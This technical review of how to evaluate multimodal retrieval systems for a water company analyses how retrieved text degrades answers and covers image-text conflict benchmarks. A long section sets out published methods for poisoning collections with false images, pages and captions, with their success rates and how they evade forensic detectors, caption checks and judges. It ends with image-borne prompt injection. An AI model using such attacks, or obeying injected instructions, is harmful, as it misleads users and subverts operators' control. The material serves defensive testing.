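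The evidence scores are uncertain. Human ratings of how fully a system had covered the reference evidence correlated at 0.50 with each other but only at 0.31 with the automatic scores. For the winner, the correlation with the automatic scores was 0.06. The winner had submitted only text, which the raters often thought sufficient even where the reference evidence included the claim's image. Three claims are too few to separate the top two systems when the automatic scores agree so weakly with human ratings.

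A good result here is also weak evidence that a system can read charts. When Upravitelev and colleagues removed the component that searches with the image and the claim together, the score of one version of their system fell from 0.336 to 0.118. Shrinking all images by a factor of eight lowered it only from 0.336 to 0.331. The task therefore depends heavily on finding related pictures and hardly at all on fine detail. Reading a reservoir level off an axis depends on fine detail instead. For its own photographs, the water company can store the date, place and source with each index entry and check whether the system detects a caption that contradicts them.

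### Correct answers lost after retrieval

Retrieved text can do harm even when it is true. Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, gave six small open models questions about images, first without retrieved text and then with it, and counted the answers that got worse. They used three kinds of images:

- For chest X-rays, the models received five radiology reports. The correct one was in the middle, and the other four were distractors.
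- For satellite images, they received one encyclopedia paragraph about the right type of scene and four about other types.
- For photographs of people at work, they received a Wikipedia introduction to the occupation that did not mention gender. The models had to write a short story whose pronouns matched the person in the picture.

The degradation rate measures how much of the original success the text destroys:

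$$\text{DR} = \frac{\sum_i \max\big(0,\; S_B(i) - S_R(i)\big)}{\text{number of questions with } S_B(i) > 0}$$

S_B is the score without retrieved text and S_R the score with it. If answers are simply right or wrong, this is the share of right answers that become wrong. The correction rate is the reverse, the share of wrong answers that become right. (X-ray answers earned partial credit, so the X-ray rates are average points lost or gained.) All figures are percentages:

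| Images | Model | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | Correction rate | Degradation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | MedGemma 4B | 63.8 | 66.3 | 28.0 | 13.6 |
| X-rays | CheXagent 8B | 65.5 | 64.6 | 15.9 | 10.4 |
| People at work | Qwen2.5-VL | 84.9 | 84.3 | 26.6 | 5.4 |
| People at work | DeepSeek-VL 7B | 90.2 | 90.9 | 31.1 | 2.6 |
| Satellite | SkySenseGPT 7B | 68.9 | 65.7 | 44.7 | 24.8 |
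| Satellite | EarthDial | 93.1 | 91.3 | 60.8 | 6.5 |

Accuracy alone doesn't show how many answers retrieval changes. Out of 1,000 satellite questions, SkySenseGPT would answer 689 correctly without retrieved text. With it, the model would get about 171 of those wrong and about 139 of the other 311 right. The number of correct answers would fall by only about 32, although about 310 answers would have changed between right and wrong.

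Jung and Wang call the retrieved text accurate, but in the X-ray and satellite tests, four of the five documents were about something else, and some of the losses must come from those documents. The occupation test is cleaner because its text was true and irrelevant to the answer. In that test, the models lost 5.4% and 2.6% of their correct answers.

#### The proposed mechanism and the remedy

The explanation that Jung and Wang offer concerns attention, the set of weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. The weights add up to 1, so image and text compete for them. Jung and Wang measured the image's total share, and also its sharpness:

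$$M_{\text{vis}} = \sum_{i \in V} A_i, \qquad S_{\text{vis}} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{i \in V} \hat A_i \log \hat A_i}{\log |V|}$$

A_i is the attention weight on input token i, V is the set of image tokens, and Â_i is A_i divided by the total weight on the image tokens. Sharpness is 1 if all the attention to the image falls on one token and 0 if it is spread evenly. Both measures fell when the models received text. The models also took the wording of their answers mostly from the end of the text, and accuracy was higher when the relevant evidence was in the last fifth.

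The remedy, BAIR, first runs the model on the image and question alone and records both measures. In the run with retrieved text, it moves the model's attention to the image back toward the recorded values and reduces the weight of text at whichever end of the prompt attracts too much attention. BAIR requires no retraining and added 5–10% to the running time in two tests. But it needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an API can't use it.

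With BAIR, accuracy rose for all six models, by 0.1 to 4.2 points, and the degradation rate fell by 0.2 to 5.2 points. Both satellite models still did worse than they did with no text. Simply telling the models to trust the image changed the degradation rate by at most 1.1 points, and raised it for three of the six.

The attention measurements support the mechanism less than they seem to. Jung and Wang acknowledge that part of the drop in the image's share of attention is arithmetic, because a longer prompt divides the same total among more tokens. A bigger problem is that the attention profiles were statistically indistinguishable between successful answers and spoiled ones. Jung and Wang conclude that the models hardly use the image in either case and that many correct answers are luck. But a profile shared by successes and failures can't explain why a particular answer failed. The data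 would also fit a model that gets enough from the image with less attention.

BAIR is better evidence, since it changes the attention and the answers improve. In an experiment with MedGemma, restoring only the attention to the image reduced losses more than only penalizing the text, which supports the proposed mechanism for that model. However, MS-PoE, an existing method that only adjusts how a model represents token positions, was more accurate than BAIR for three of the six models. For those three, the evidence's position in the prompt may matter more than competition with the image. Competition for attention also doesn't fully explain the large differences between models. In a controlled test in *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs*, LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of conflicts and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%.

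The company can use the measurement without accepting the explanation. It runs each question once with only the correct image and once with the retrieved text added, then counts how many answers change from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Some answers also change between identical runs, so it should repeat the image-only run to see how many.

### Abstention and fabrication

The occupation texts did not contradict the photographs. In a cross-modal conflict, the retrieved image and text point to different answers. *When Image and Text Disagree* (Catapang, 2026) introduces CMC-Bench, a benchmark for such conflicts with 3,768 instances built from MMMU and the chart questions in ChartQA. The conflicts concern facts, dates, entities or the level of detail. The benchmark has four evidence conditions: both image and text support the correct answer, only the image does, only the text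 does, or neither does.

Catapang tested four open vision-language models. Conflicting evidence lowered their accuracy by 0.17 to 0.46 compared with agreeing evidence. The models often favored one kind of source instead of assessing which was reliable, and those that favored text were especially prone to error when only the image was right.

The models also failed in different ways. Qwen3-VL-4B abstained on 31.7% of conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B fabricated answers that neither source supported in 51.9%. Some evaluations add the abstention and fabrication rates together as a single hallucination score. A system that abstains on 45 of 100 conflicts and fabricates five answers would then score 50, the same as one that abstains on five and fabricates 45. The second system is worse for users, because an abstention at least lets them know that they have to open the chart themselves.

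An accuracy score can introduce the same confusion. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARGO-VL*, explain that CMC-Bench's official accuracy for the neither-right condition counts any response that follows neither source as correct, whether it is an abstention or an invented third answer. Jiang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle conflicts, partly on other questions from CMC-Bench, and it scored 98.2% in this condition. They gave credit only for abstaining during training, but the benchmark score doesn't show how often the model abstained.

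Even with this training, the model answered only 48.1% of questions correctly when the image alone was right, compared with 99.1% when image and text agreed. GPT-4o, without special training, scored 44.5% when only the image was right. With 283 test questions, each score has a margin of error of about six points, so the trained model's advantage over GPT-4o is uncertain. Its drop of about 50 points from the questions where image and text agreed is far larger than that margin.

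### When it is reasonable to prefer text

Following the text is sometimes right, such as when the chart is a blurred thumbnail and the paragraph is a later correction. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) tests whether models adjust to the quality of each source. As the researchers degraded the image or the text step by step, the models' preferences shifted along a smooth S-shaped curve. The curves differed between models and datasets, so a model can respond to quality and still lean too far toward one source.

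Text inside a photograph usually helps a model work out where it was taken, but it can also mislead the model. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models from seven providers to locate photographs. One scene is in Holland, Michigan, where the signs may suggest the Netherlands but the surroundings suggest North America. When the researchers erased the signs from photographs, every model did worse, by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point location score. When they replaced the signs with text that pointed to another place, the median error grew from 282 km with the original signs to 1,347 km.

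Part of that increase comes from losing the helpful sign, so the fairer comparison is with the images where the sign was erased. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.0 with the original signs, 50.2 with none and 44.4 with misleading ones. The false text therefore lowered its score by about six points, and 8% of its guesses landed within 50 km of the false location. Across all 20 models, that share ranged from 6.5% to 20.1%.

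Newer models still treat images and text unequally, in ways that depend on the task. In *Which Source Wins?* (2026), six open models moved away from a degraded chart more readily than from degraded text. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash showed the same pattern on 229 chart conflicts. On arithmetic problems, however, five of the six open models moved away from degraded text more readily. A company can't assume that a model that handles conflicts well in one kind of document will do so in another.

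The order of image and text also affects some models' answers. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) presented the same evidence once as text and once as an image, and several models shifted toward the image's answer when the image came after the text. LLaVA models stayed with the text in either order.

Preferring the text to the image is an error if the question asks what the image shows, or if the text is about another year, place or person. It is reasonable if the text corrects the image or if the image is too poor to read. If nothing indicates which source is better, the system should report both values and note that they differ. The company should settle these rules before it looks at any results.

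### A four-condition test

The water company can build its own version of CMC-Bench from its image-dependent questions. It should leave out any that the model answers correctly in the closed-book run, because a model that remembers the right answer would pass three of the four conditions without reading anything. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (Jia, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that models can recognize conflicts but tend to favor what they already know over the evidence supplied.

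For each remaining question, the evaluator prepares four sets of evidence. For the month in which Northfield was lowest in 2023, they could be:

| Condition | Image | Text | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Final 2023 chart, lowest in September | "Northfield was lowest in September." | September |
| Only the image right | Final 2023 chart, lowest in September | "As of 2 September, August was the lowest month." | September |
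| Only the text right | Chart marked "provisional", lowest in August | "Final figures put the low point in September." | September |
| Neither right | 2022 chart | A passage about Eastmoor | Abstain |

The date in the draft and the word "provisional" are essential because, without such clues, the system could not determine which source the evaluator considers correct, and the best answer would be to report the disagreement. In the neither-right condition, the evidence should fail to answer the question. If the chart and the passage both gave the same false month, a system that repeated it would be working as the company intended.

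The evaluator gives the evidence directly to the generator, so that retrieval can't affect the result, and keeps the text about the same length across conditions. Half the runs put the image first and half put it last. The prompt should be the one employees use. Adding a hint that some questions have no answer would make the system look more cautious than it is. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) avoids such hints in its test of 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions.

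Each response is correct, wrong or abstained. Reporting both values without choosing counts as abstaining. In the neither-right condition, "September" is wrong even though it happens to be true, because nothing in the evidence supports it. For every wrong answer, the evaluator also notes whether it matches one of the sources or none. With 96 questions, the results might look like this:

| Condition | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
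|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 86 | 6 | 4 |
| Only the image right | 44 | 45 | 7 |
| Only the text right | 79 | 10 | 7 |
| Neither right | – | 60 | 36 |

The combined accuracy of 73% (209 out of 288) on the three answerable conditions obscures how much they differ. The system loses 42 correct answers when the text is out of date but only seven when the chart is. If 40 of the 45 wrong answers in the image-only condition repeat the month in the draft, text is overriding the chart. If most match neither source, the system is probably misreading the chart or making answers up. It also answers 60 of the 96 questions for which it has no evidence, and better chart reading wouldn't fix that.

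A system that always copied the text would do well in two of the four conditions, and one that always abstained would be perfect in the last. The company should therefore also report the share of questions for which all four responses are right. Jiang and colleagues likewise score the four versions of a question together.

The same test can show whether a fix works. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) includes a prompt instructing the model to list separately what the image shows and what the text claims, say whether they conflict, and only then answer. The prompt is easy to try, although Tian, Si and colleagues (2026) found in *CrossCheck-Bench* that common prompting strategies brought only marginal gains on their contradiction questions. The prompt also instructs the model to favor the image in a conflict. If correct answers rise when only the image is right but fall by as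 much when only the text is right, the prompt has merely replaced a preference for text with a preference for images.

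## Testing against false images planted in the collection

Nobody was trying to deceive the system in the four-condition test. But the water company also indexes contractors' slide decks, public web pages and photographs that customers send in, and anyone who can add a file to these sources can add a false one. Poisoning means placing false material in a collection so that the system retrieves it and answers from it. An attacker might want employees to read that Northfield was lowest in May, for example. (An image can also carry a hidden command to the model, which is the subject of the next section.)

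### Two conditions and three success rates

A poisoned item succeeds only if the retriever returns it for the attacker's target question and the generator then gives the answer the attacker wants. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. A false chart does no harm if it ranks 40th and the generator receives only the first five items, or if it ranks first but the generator does not use it.

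Each condition has its own attack success rate, and a third rate covers the whole system:

$$\text{ASR}_R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[p_i \in R(q_i, \tilde D)\big], \qquad \text{ASR}_G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[M(q_i, \{p_i\}) \approx \tilde a_i\big]$$

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[p_i \in R(q_i, \tilde D) \ \text{and}\ M(q_i, R(q_i, \tilde D)) \approx \tilde a_i\big]$$

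Here m is the number of targeted questions, p_i is the false item for question q_i, D̃ is the collection with the false item added, and ã_i is the attacker's answer. The sign ≈ means two answers agree in meaning. For the generation rate, the evaluator gives the false item directly to the generator, without running the search.

Suppose the retriever returns the false item for 80 of 100 questions, and the generator gives the attacker's answer to 70 of 100 when it receives the item directly. If the two stages are independent, the full attack succeeds on 56% of questions. Papers use "attack success rate" for more than one of these quantities, so 70% in one paper and 56% in another could describe the same system.

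The rates also depend on the attacker's access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows a model's parameters and can use them to tune an image. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters but may still know which questions people will ask.

### False images with false captions

Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MM-POISONRAG*, planted one false picture with a matching false caption for each targeted question. In the black-box version, the attacker knew only the question and its correct answer. In the stronger version, the attacker also knew the retriever's parameters. They used two benchmarks, MultimodalQA (MMQA), where the generator received one retrieved pair, and WebQA, where it received two. They kept only questions that two models had answered incorrectly without retrieval. With CLIP as the retriever and LLaVA as the generator, the results were as follows, in percent:

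| Benchmark | Attacker knows the retriever | False pair retrieved | Attacker's answer given | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMQA | No | 36.0 | 22.4 | 59.2 → 41.6 |
| MMQA | Yes | 88.8 | 56.8 | 59.2 → 11.2 |
| WebQA | No | 58.1 | 19.4 | 26.0 → 21.2 |
| WebQA | Yes | 99.8 | 23.0 | 26.0 → 16.0 |

In other configurations, the black-box attack reached 46.4% on MMQA, while 56.8% remained the highest rate with access to the retriever.

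The WebQA rows show why retrieval and answering need separate rates. The retriever returned the false pair almost every time, yet the system gave the attacker's answer to fewer than a quarter of the questions. Ha and colleagues point out that the second retrieved pair was often a true one, which gave the model a chance to answer correctly.

Another reason may be that many "successes" on WebQA were wrong answers the model would have given anyway. When retrieval of the false pair rose by 42 points, from 58.1% to 99.8%, the success rate rose by less than four. Extrapolating linearly to zero retrieval gives a success rate of about 14%, though this estimate is rough because the two attacks used somewhat different images. Confirming the explanation would require running the model on the clean collection and scoring its output against the attacker's answers.

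*MM-POISONRAG* also includes attacks that target every question at once. When the attacker had full access to all the models, a single planted pair reduced accuracy on WebQA to below 1%. These attacks exploit the modality gap described earlier, because an image moved toward the region where the text questions lie can outrank ordinary images for all of them. They transferred less well to other retrievers.

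Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *POISONED-MRAG*, studied questions that come with a picture, such as "Which building is shown in the attached photo?" (Liang and colleagues cite the paper under a newer title, *MRAG-Corrupter*.) The attacker could neither see the collection nor query the generator, and knew the retriever in one setting but had no access to it in the other. With five false pairs per question in a collection of 481,782, the attack succeeded up to 98% of the time. The five pairs were about 0.001% of the collection, but the attack depends on their share of the retrieved items. If the generator reads five items or fewer, five false pairs can fill every place, leaving no true pair to contradict them.

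### False page images

Shereen and colleagues attacked systems that store a picture of each document page by adding a single false page image to collections of 1,000 and 1,538 pages. In the basic test, the attacker targeted one question and knew both the retriever and the generator. CLIP always ranked the false page first. The newer retrievers ColPali and GME ranked it first in 40–80% of runs and among the first five in 80–100%.

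The attack failed when the attacker had to prepare the page using models other than those under attack, and no retriever returned the page in its top five results. Asking a commercial image generator to draw a suitable page worked better. Pages drawn by Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first in at least 60% of runs, and those drawn by GPT-5 in 20–40%.

The generation-stage score measures how similar the system's answer was to the attacker's answer, with 1 meaning a word-for-word match. As a baseline, pages prepared against the wrong models scored 0.46 when given directly to the generator, presumably because a normal answer and a false answer to the same question share much of their wording. Gemini's pages scored 0.40 to 0.55, so they changed the answers little or not at all. GPT-5's pages scored up to 0.88.

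Each rate in the basic test comes from five runs against one question, so a single run changes it by 20 percentage points. The difference between full access and no access is large enough to trust despite this, but the differences between individual retrievers are not. A universal version of the attack, meant to disrupt every question, worked only against CLIP; ColPali and GME never ranked its page first. Shereen and colleagues found a clear modality gap in CLIP and a very small one in the other two, which fits the explanation above.

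### False captions on true images

An attacker may be unable to change a picture but able to edit its caption, as on many shopping sites and in news archives. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, tested this case with true images, false captions and no access to the models. The caption raises the item's score in systems that combine image and caption similarity, and it carries the false statement to the generator.

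The highest attack success rates were 91.6% on MMQA and 66.7% on WebQA. The 91.6% was for a system using the retriever SigLIP, which found the correct image for only 15.2% of MMQA questions in the clean collection. With CLIP and OpenCLIP, which found it for more than 96%, the attack success rate was between 40% and 53%.

Some of those successes can't have resulted from the attack. With CLIP as the retriever and BLIP-2 as the generator, the false caption was retrieved for 40.4% of questions, but the reported success rate is 50.0%. Part of the gap is probably due to different denominators. The published success rates don't all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of the full 230, but they do out of 202, so Edemacu and Shokri seem to have measured success on a subset. A 50.0% success rate on 202 questions is 101 successes, but the false caption was retrieved for only 93 questions, so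 at least eight answers were counted as successes even though the generator never received the caption.

Under the scoring rule, an attack succeeded if the system's answer appeared anywhere in the false caption, so a short answer such as a color or a name could match by coincidence. An evaluator can catch such cases by applying the same rule to answers from the clean collection.

The attack also works only if the generator reads captions. In the design suggested earlier for the water company, descriptions are used only for search, so the attack's false statement couldn't reach the generator.

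### An attacker who doesn't know the questions

All the targeted attacks above assume that the attacker knows what people will ask. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, dropped that assumption. Their attacker had a sample of data similar to the hospital's collection but no access to user questions or the generator's parameters. The planted entries made up less than 1% of each collection. Almost invisible changes to the planted images made the retriever return them for many different patients, and the attached reports contained plausible errors, such as the wrong severity.

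The attack lowered the average task score by 8.78% compared with clean retrieval. Performance recovered when Yang and colleagues paired the altered images with true reports, and also when they paired the false reports with unaltered images, so both conditions from the start of this section mattered in practice.

Results vary widely around the average. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 93.3 on one set of tissue images with clean retrieval, and 78.4 or 70.6 under attack, depending on the retriever. GPT-5's score on yes/no questions about chest X-rays barely changed, from 93.9 with clean retrieval to 92.0 or 93.5 under attack.

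Gemini 2.5 scored higher on the same X-ray questions under attack with CLIP (76.1) than with clean retrieval (72.6), probably because the clean score is an average over retrievers while the attacked score is for CLIP alone. A clean control has to use the same retriever and generator as the attacked run.

### When only the image is false

In *Vis-Poison*, Liang and colleagues removed false text from the attack. The attacker adds one altered image per question but cannot control its caption or access the retriever, captioner or generator. To make the image, the attacker takes a real picture and changes only the detail the question asks about. For instance, a pub's red downspouts become black.

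The retrieval condition holds because the altered image still shows the right subject. In 180 pairs of clean and altered images, the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the two versions was below 0.2 for 98.9% of image vectors and 88.3% of caption vectors. The generation condition holds because the question directs the model to the altered detail. Captioning models rarely mention details like the rooster's toes, so an altered image's caption can be entirely true.

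The main test used 1,260 altered images, with 140 for each of nine kinds of change. Liang and colleagues added them to collections of up to 30,000 photographs from COCO or Flickr30k, two standard sets of everyday scenes. They tested caption-based retrieval with nine captioning models and shared-embedding retrieval with three encoders. Six generators, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered from the single top-ranked image. With 30,000 photographs, the ranges were:

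| | Caption-based retrieval | Shared-embedding retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| False image ranked first | 57.2–88.0% | 66.8–87.7% |
| End-to-end success | 40.16–65.40% | 45.63–63.89% |

When the generators received the false image directly, they gave the attacker's answer 68.1–73.1% of the time. They were thus about equally vulnerable, and most of the variation came from the search. Better captions made the attack easier because they help the retriever find any image, true or false. On COCO, the false image ranked first for 57.2% of questions with captions by Llama 4 Scout and for 79.8% with captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

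Success rates also varied with the kind of change. At the generation stage, changes of color succeeded 86.9% of the time; changes to signs, labels and printed numbers, 78.6%; changes to the number of objects, 58.0%; and changes to their position, 53.9%. The signs category is probably the closest to the water company's charts, but the questions were about photographs, so the result is only weak evidence about charts.

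#### What the model already knew

A false image may fill a gap in a model's knowledge or displace a correct answer. Liang and colleagues separate the two with a closed-book run and define three rates:

- The poison override rate (POR) is the share of questions on which the false image produces the attacker's answer, among those the model answers correctly in the closed-book run.
- The poison induction rate (PIR) is the same share among the questions it answers incorrectly in that run.
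- The clean help rate (CHR) is the share of those incorrectly answered questions that the model gets right when it receives the true image.

The override rate averaged 62.4% over the six generators and was above 59% for each. The induction rate appears only in a chart, but it follows from the other numbers. If k is the share of questions the model answers correctly in the closed-book run, then

$$\text{ASR}_G = k \cdot \text{POR} + (1-k)\cdot \text{PIR}$$

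On average, k was 0.493 and the generation success rate was 0.698. Solving for PIR gives (0.698 − 0.493 × 0.624) / 0.507, or about 0.77. Knowing the answer therefore gave modest protection, reducing the attack's success rate from about 77% to 62%.

The clean help rate measures how much the model gains from relying on images. Liang and colleagues sorted the questions with two other models, calling a question easy if both answered it correctly and hard if neither did. When the generators failed easy questions, true images corrected their answers more often than false images changed them to the attacker's answer. On hard questions, the reverse was true. A model that ignored images would resist the attack but also lose the help from true images, so an evaluator should report both rates.

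The word "override" may make the result sound worse than it is. The generators were prompted to answer based on the retrieved image, so models that did so were following instructions. A company would want the same behavior when this year's chart should replace what the model learned from last year's. Some correct closed-book answers must also have been lucky guesses, since questions such as whether a coin has an even or odd number of stars have only two possible answers.

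#### How far the result reaches

The success rates cover only images that passed a check. Liang and colleagues attempted 6,046 alterations, and a verifying model accepted 4,416 of them (73%) as clearly showing the false answer. Counting every rejected image as a failed attack would lower the end-to-end range to roughly 29–48%, which is somewhat too low because rejected images sometimes work. In a separate test of 180 images without the check, GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer for 60.0% of them, compared with 73.9% of the 134 that had passed, so the other 46 must have produced about nine successes. The right figure depends on the attacker, and the published rates apply to one who has time to discard bad images before planting any.

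More importantly, the background photographs were generic. They came from COCO and Flickr30k, which contain street scenes, pets and people playing sports. For a question about a particular pub, the altered photograph may have been the only picture of that pub in the collection. Liang and colleagues mention only the altered image and the benign background, and don't say whether they also included the clean original. But the water company's collection would contain the true chart, probably in several copies. The small cosine distances suggest a near tie between the true and false images, so trivial differences could decide which ranks first.

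Retrieving one image per question helps the attacker further, because the generator receives either the false image or an irrelevant one, never two conflicting images of the same scene. The end-to-end rates therefore describe attacks on a collection that has no correct image for the targeted question, such as a question about a new event that nobody has documented yet. They are weaker evidence about a collection that already contains the correct image.

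One model, Gemma 4 31B, chose the false answers, planned the changes, verified the images and judged the final answers. The judging is the least worrying of these steps because comparing two short answers is easy. On samples of 120, the judge agreed closely with people, and Cohen's kappa was 0.89 for the attacker's answers. Agreement on whether an altered image showed the false answer was lower, at 0.73 on 100 images. Some images that passed the check probably didn't show the false answer clearly, which would make the attack look weaker than it is.

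### What defenses catch

Image forensics tools detect traces of editing in the pixels. Liang and colleagues ran one called TruFor on 180 of their altered images at its default threshold, and it blocked seven of them (3.89%). TruFor dates from 2023, so newer detectors may do better. But even a perfect detector would only detect editing, so it would pass the unedited 2018 photograph of a dry lakebed with a false date, and it might block an accurate chart that someone had cropped and brightened.

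The text-side checks from the first section combined a filter for attempts to manipulate a model with a fact-check against the web. They blocked every sample of an earlier attack that puts instructions in text, but 22.78% of the captions (41 of 180). They can detect little when the caption is true and only the image is false.

Liang and colleagues didn't report how many clean images the same checks would block, so neither number comes with a false-alarm rate. If the text checks also stopped 23% of true captions, they would be worthless. Ha and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate by setting each of two detectors to flag 5% of clean entries. The detector that compared each image with its caption caught none of the planted pairs. The other, which looked for odd text or odd pixels, caught between 3.2% and 10.4%, depending on the attack. It caught 3.2% and 4.0% for the attacks aimed at all questions,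 so it flagged those false entries less often than clean ones.

Comparing images with their captions fails because an attacker who supplies both can make them agree. Edemacu and Shokri found that even false captions on true images matched the images about as well as the original captions did.

Another commonly proposed defense is to reword the user's question before the search. In *Hidden in the Metadata*, this reduced the highest attack success rate only from 91.6% to 87.1%. Liu and colleagues found that it weakened attacks with matching images and text but had little effect when the two didn't match. Methods that changed how the system retrieves did lower attack success, but they also made the system less useful.

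#### Retrieving more images

In *Vis-Poison*, average generation success fell from 70.6% to 63.1% with three retrieved images instead of one. The test used 180 cases in which the false image ranked first, and the drop ranged from 3.3 to 11.1 points across the generators. The other two images came from the same generic background, so they probably contained nothing relevant to the question. The experiment doesn't show whether a true picture of the same scene would have helped much more or caused the kind of conflict described in the previous section.

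When Shereen and colleagues retrieved five page images instead of one, attacks designed for a single image stopped working. Attacks designed for five images partly worked against CLIP, with an average similarity of 0.57 to the attacker's answer, but still failed against ColPali and GME. Retrieving more images therefore helps, but it makes inputs longer and brings in more irrelevant material.

#### Asking a model to check the evidence

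Shereen and colleagues also used vision-language models to judge whether the retrieved page was relevant and whether the answer followed from it. Two of the three judges gave the attacks scores close to zero. When the attacker tuned the page to fool a particular judge, that judge gave it average scores of at least 0.79, but the other judges were not fooled. So a judge that the attacker doesn't know may help against this attack.

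A judge would probably do little against *Vis-Poison*. The pages in Shereen and colleagues' main attack started as documents unrelated to the question, which a judge can detect. An image in *Vis-Poison* is about the right subject and shows the false answer. A support judge given the Northfield chart would correctly find that it supports "May", because the error is in the chart itself.

#### Isolating entries

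IRAG, a defense by Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), isolates retrieved image-text entries from one another to reduce the influence of poisoned text, according to Liang and colleagues. This can keep one false entry from affecting how the model reads the others. It can also expose a disagreement, for example if the model answers "May" from one chart and "September" from two others. Isolation can't show which answer is true, and it can't expose a disagreement if the retriever returns only one image or if all the retrieved entries support the same false answer. Because IRAG's stated target is false text, an evaluator should test it separately on false images with true captions.

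#### Provenance records

A provenance record shows where a file came from, who added it and when. It can include a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they do. If the company stores a hash when it approves the Northfield chart, it can later show that nobody has replaced the file. A digital signature can also show which organization vouched for the file.

None of this shows that the chart was correct when the company approved it. An employee can sign a mistaken chart, and a customer can submit an altered photograph under their own name. A missing record isn't proof of tampering, since most old scans won't have one. Resizing an image changes its hash, so the company has to record the versions it makes. The record should cover the caption as well as the image, because a hash of the pixels alone would not detect the attack in *Hidden in the Metadata*.

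Provenance is most useful for deciding what may enter the collection and which items to prefer when they conflict. For example, the company could answer questions about reservoir levels only from charts that its hydrology department has approved. This would exclude an outsider's false chart no matter how convincing it looked, but not one from an insider with approval rights. The defense tests above didn't include provenance records, so there is no success rate to compare with the 3.89% and 22.78%.

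### A test plan with clean controls

The company should run the test on a separate copy of the collection, so that no employee ever sees a false chart as evidence. For each image-dependent question, it fixes one wrong answer in advance and prepares one false image that a person has checked. It also records what the imagined attacker can do, such as submitting photographs but not editing captions. Five runs then use the same questions, models and prompts. Results for 96 questions might be:

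| Run | False image retrieved | Attacker's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean collection | – | 4 | 60 |
| A second true copy of each image added | – | 4 | 61 |
| False image added, true image kept | 52 | 35 | 38 |
| False image added, true image removed | 79 | 55 | 9 |
| False image given directly to the generator | – | 67 | 8 |

With the true image in place, the retrieval success rate is 52/96, or 54%, and the generation success rate is 67/96, or 70%. For the end-to-end rate, the company counts only cases where the system both retrieved the false image and gave the attacker's answer. Suppose 33 of the 35 meet both conditions, for a rate of 33/96, or 34%. If two of those 33 questions already had the attacker's answer in the clean run, the false image changed at most 31 answers. As in the earlier tests, repeating the clean run shows how many answers change even when the collection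 stays the same.

The run with a second true copy checks whether adding any image disturbs the system. The run without the true image represents a gap in the collection and comes closest to the conditions in *Vis-Poison*. In this example, the system gives the attacker's answer in 57% of cases when the true image is missing and 36% when it is present. The first figure applies to new events and the second to established records, so both are worth measuring.

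The company should also split the results by the outcome of the closed-book run and report the override, induction and clean help rates. If each group has about half of the 96 questions, the 95% margin of error for the override rate would be roughly 14 percentage points, so small differences between generators could be due to chance.

#### Counting false alarms

Every defense needs a test on clean images as well as false ones. The clean set should include images with ordinary edits, such as crops, brightened scans and charts with translated labels, because a forensic detector may flag them. It should also include true images that look surprising, like a reservoir at a record low.

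False images are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can bury them. If π is the share of false images in the collection, d the share of them that a detector flags, and f the share of clean images it flags, then the share of flagged images that are really false is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose the company has 20,000 images, of which ten are false. A detector with the best rates that Ha and colleagues measured, d = 0.104 and f = 0.05, would flag about 1,000 clean images and one false one. Someone would have to review all of these to find the false one and would still miss the other nine.

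A clean set of 180 images is too small to rule this out. If a detector raised no false alarms on it, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7%, by the calculation used earlier for zero out of 35. In a collection of 20,000, that would mean about 330 false alarms.

The company then repeats the clean run and the attacked run with the defense switched on. The clean run shows how many correct answers are lost because of the defense, for instance when it blocks true charts. If the attacker's answers drop from 35 to 20 but correct answers in the clean collection drop from 60 to 40, the defense does more harm than good unless attacks are common. A last run should use false images prepared by someone who knows about the defense. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, attacks that a judge had caught got past it once the attacker planned for it.

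## Testing against instructions carried by images

An image-borne instruction is text or a signal in an image that a model treats as a command, such as an order to avoid a topic or copy a private file. A false chart of the Northfield reservoir, by contrast, can mislead the system only about Northfield. Image-borne instructions are a form of what security researchers call prompt injection, in which an outsider gets instructions into a model's input.

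False images and images that carry instructions need different tests. A system that repeats a false chart has at least answered from its evidence. A system that obeys an instruction in an image may have read the image correctly, and its mistake is to follow the instruction. The instruction can take effect during any task in which the model receives the image, even if the user's question is unrelated. The damage depends on what the system can do. A system that only writes answers can give a bad one, while an agent (a system in which the model can use tools) can also change files or send messages.

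### Why a model may obey an image

A vision-language model writes its answer piece by piece, and it computes the probability of each piece from everything it has received so far:

$$P\big(y_j \mid s,\, u,\, t,\, g(I),\, y_{<j}\big)$$

Here s is the operator's standing instructions, u the user's request, t the retrieved text, I the image, and y_{<j} the answer up to that point. The network g turns the image into vectors that join the same sequence as the text. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to rank the operator and the user above retrieved material. But this ranking is only learned, and nothing in the computation prevents words in t or I from having the same effect as words in u.

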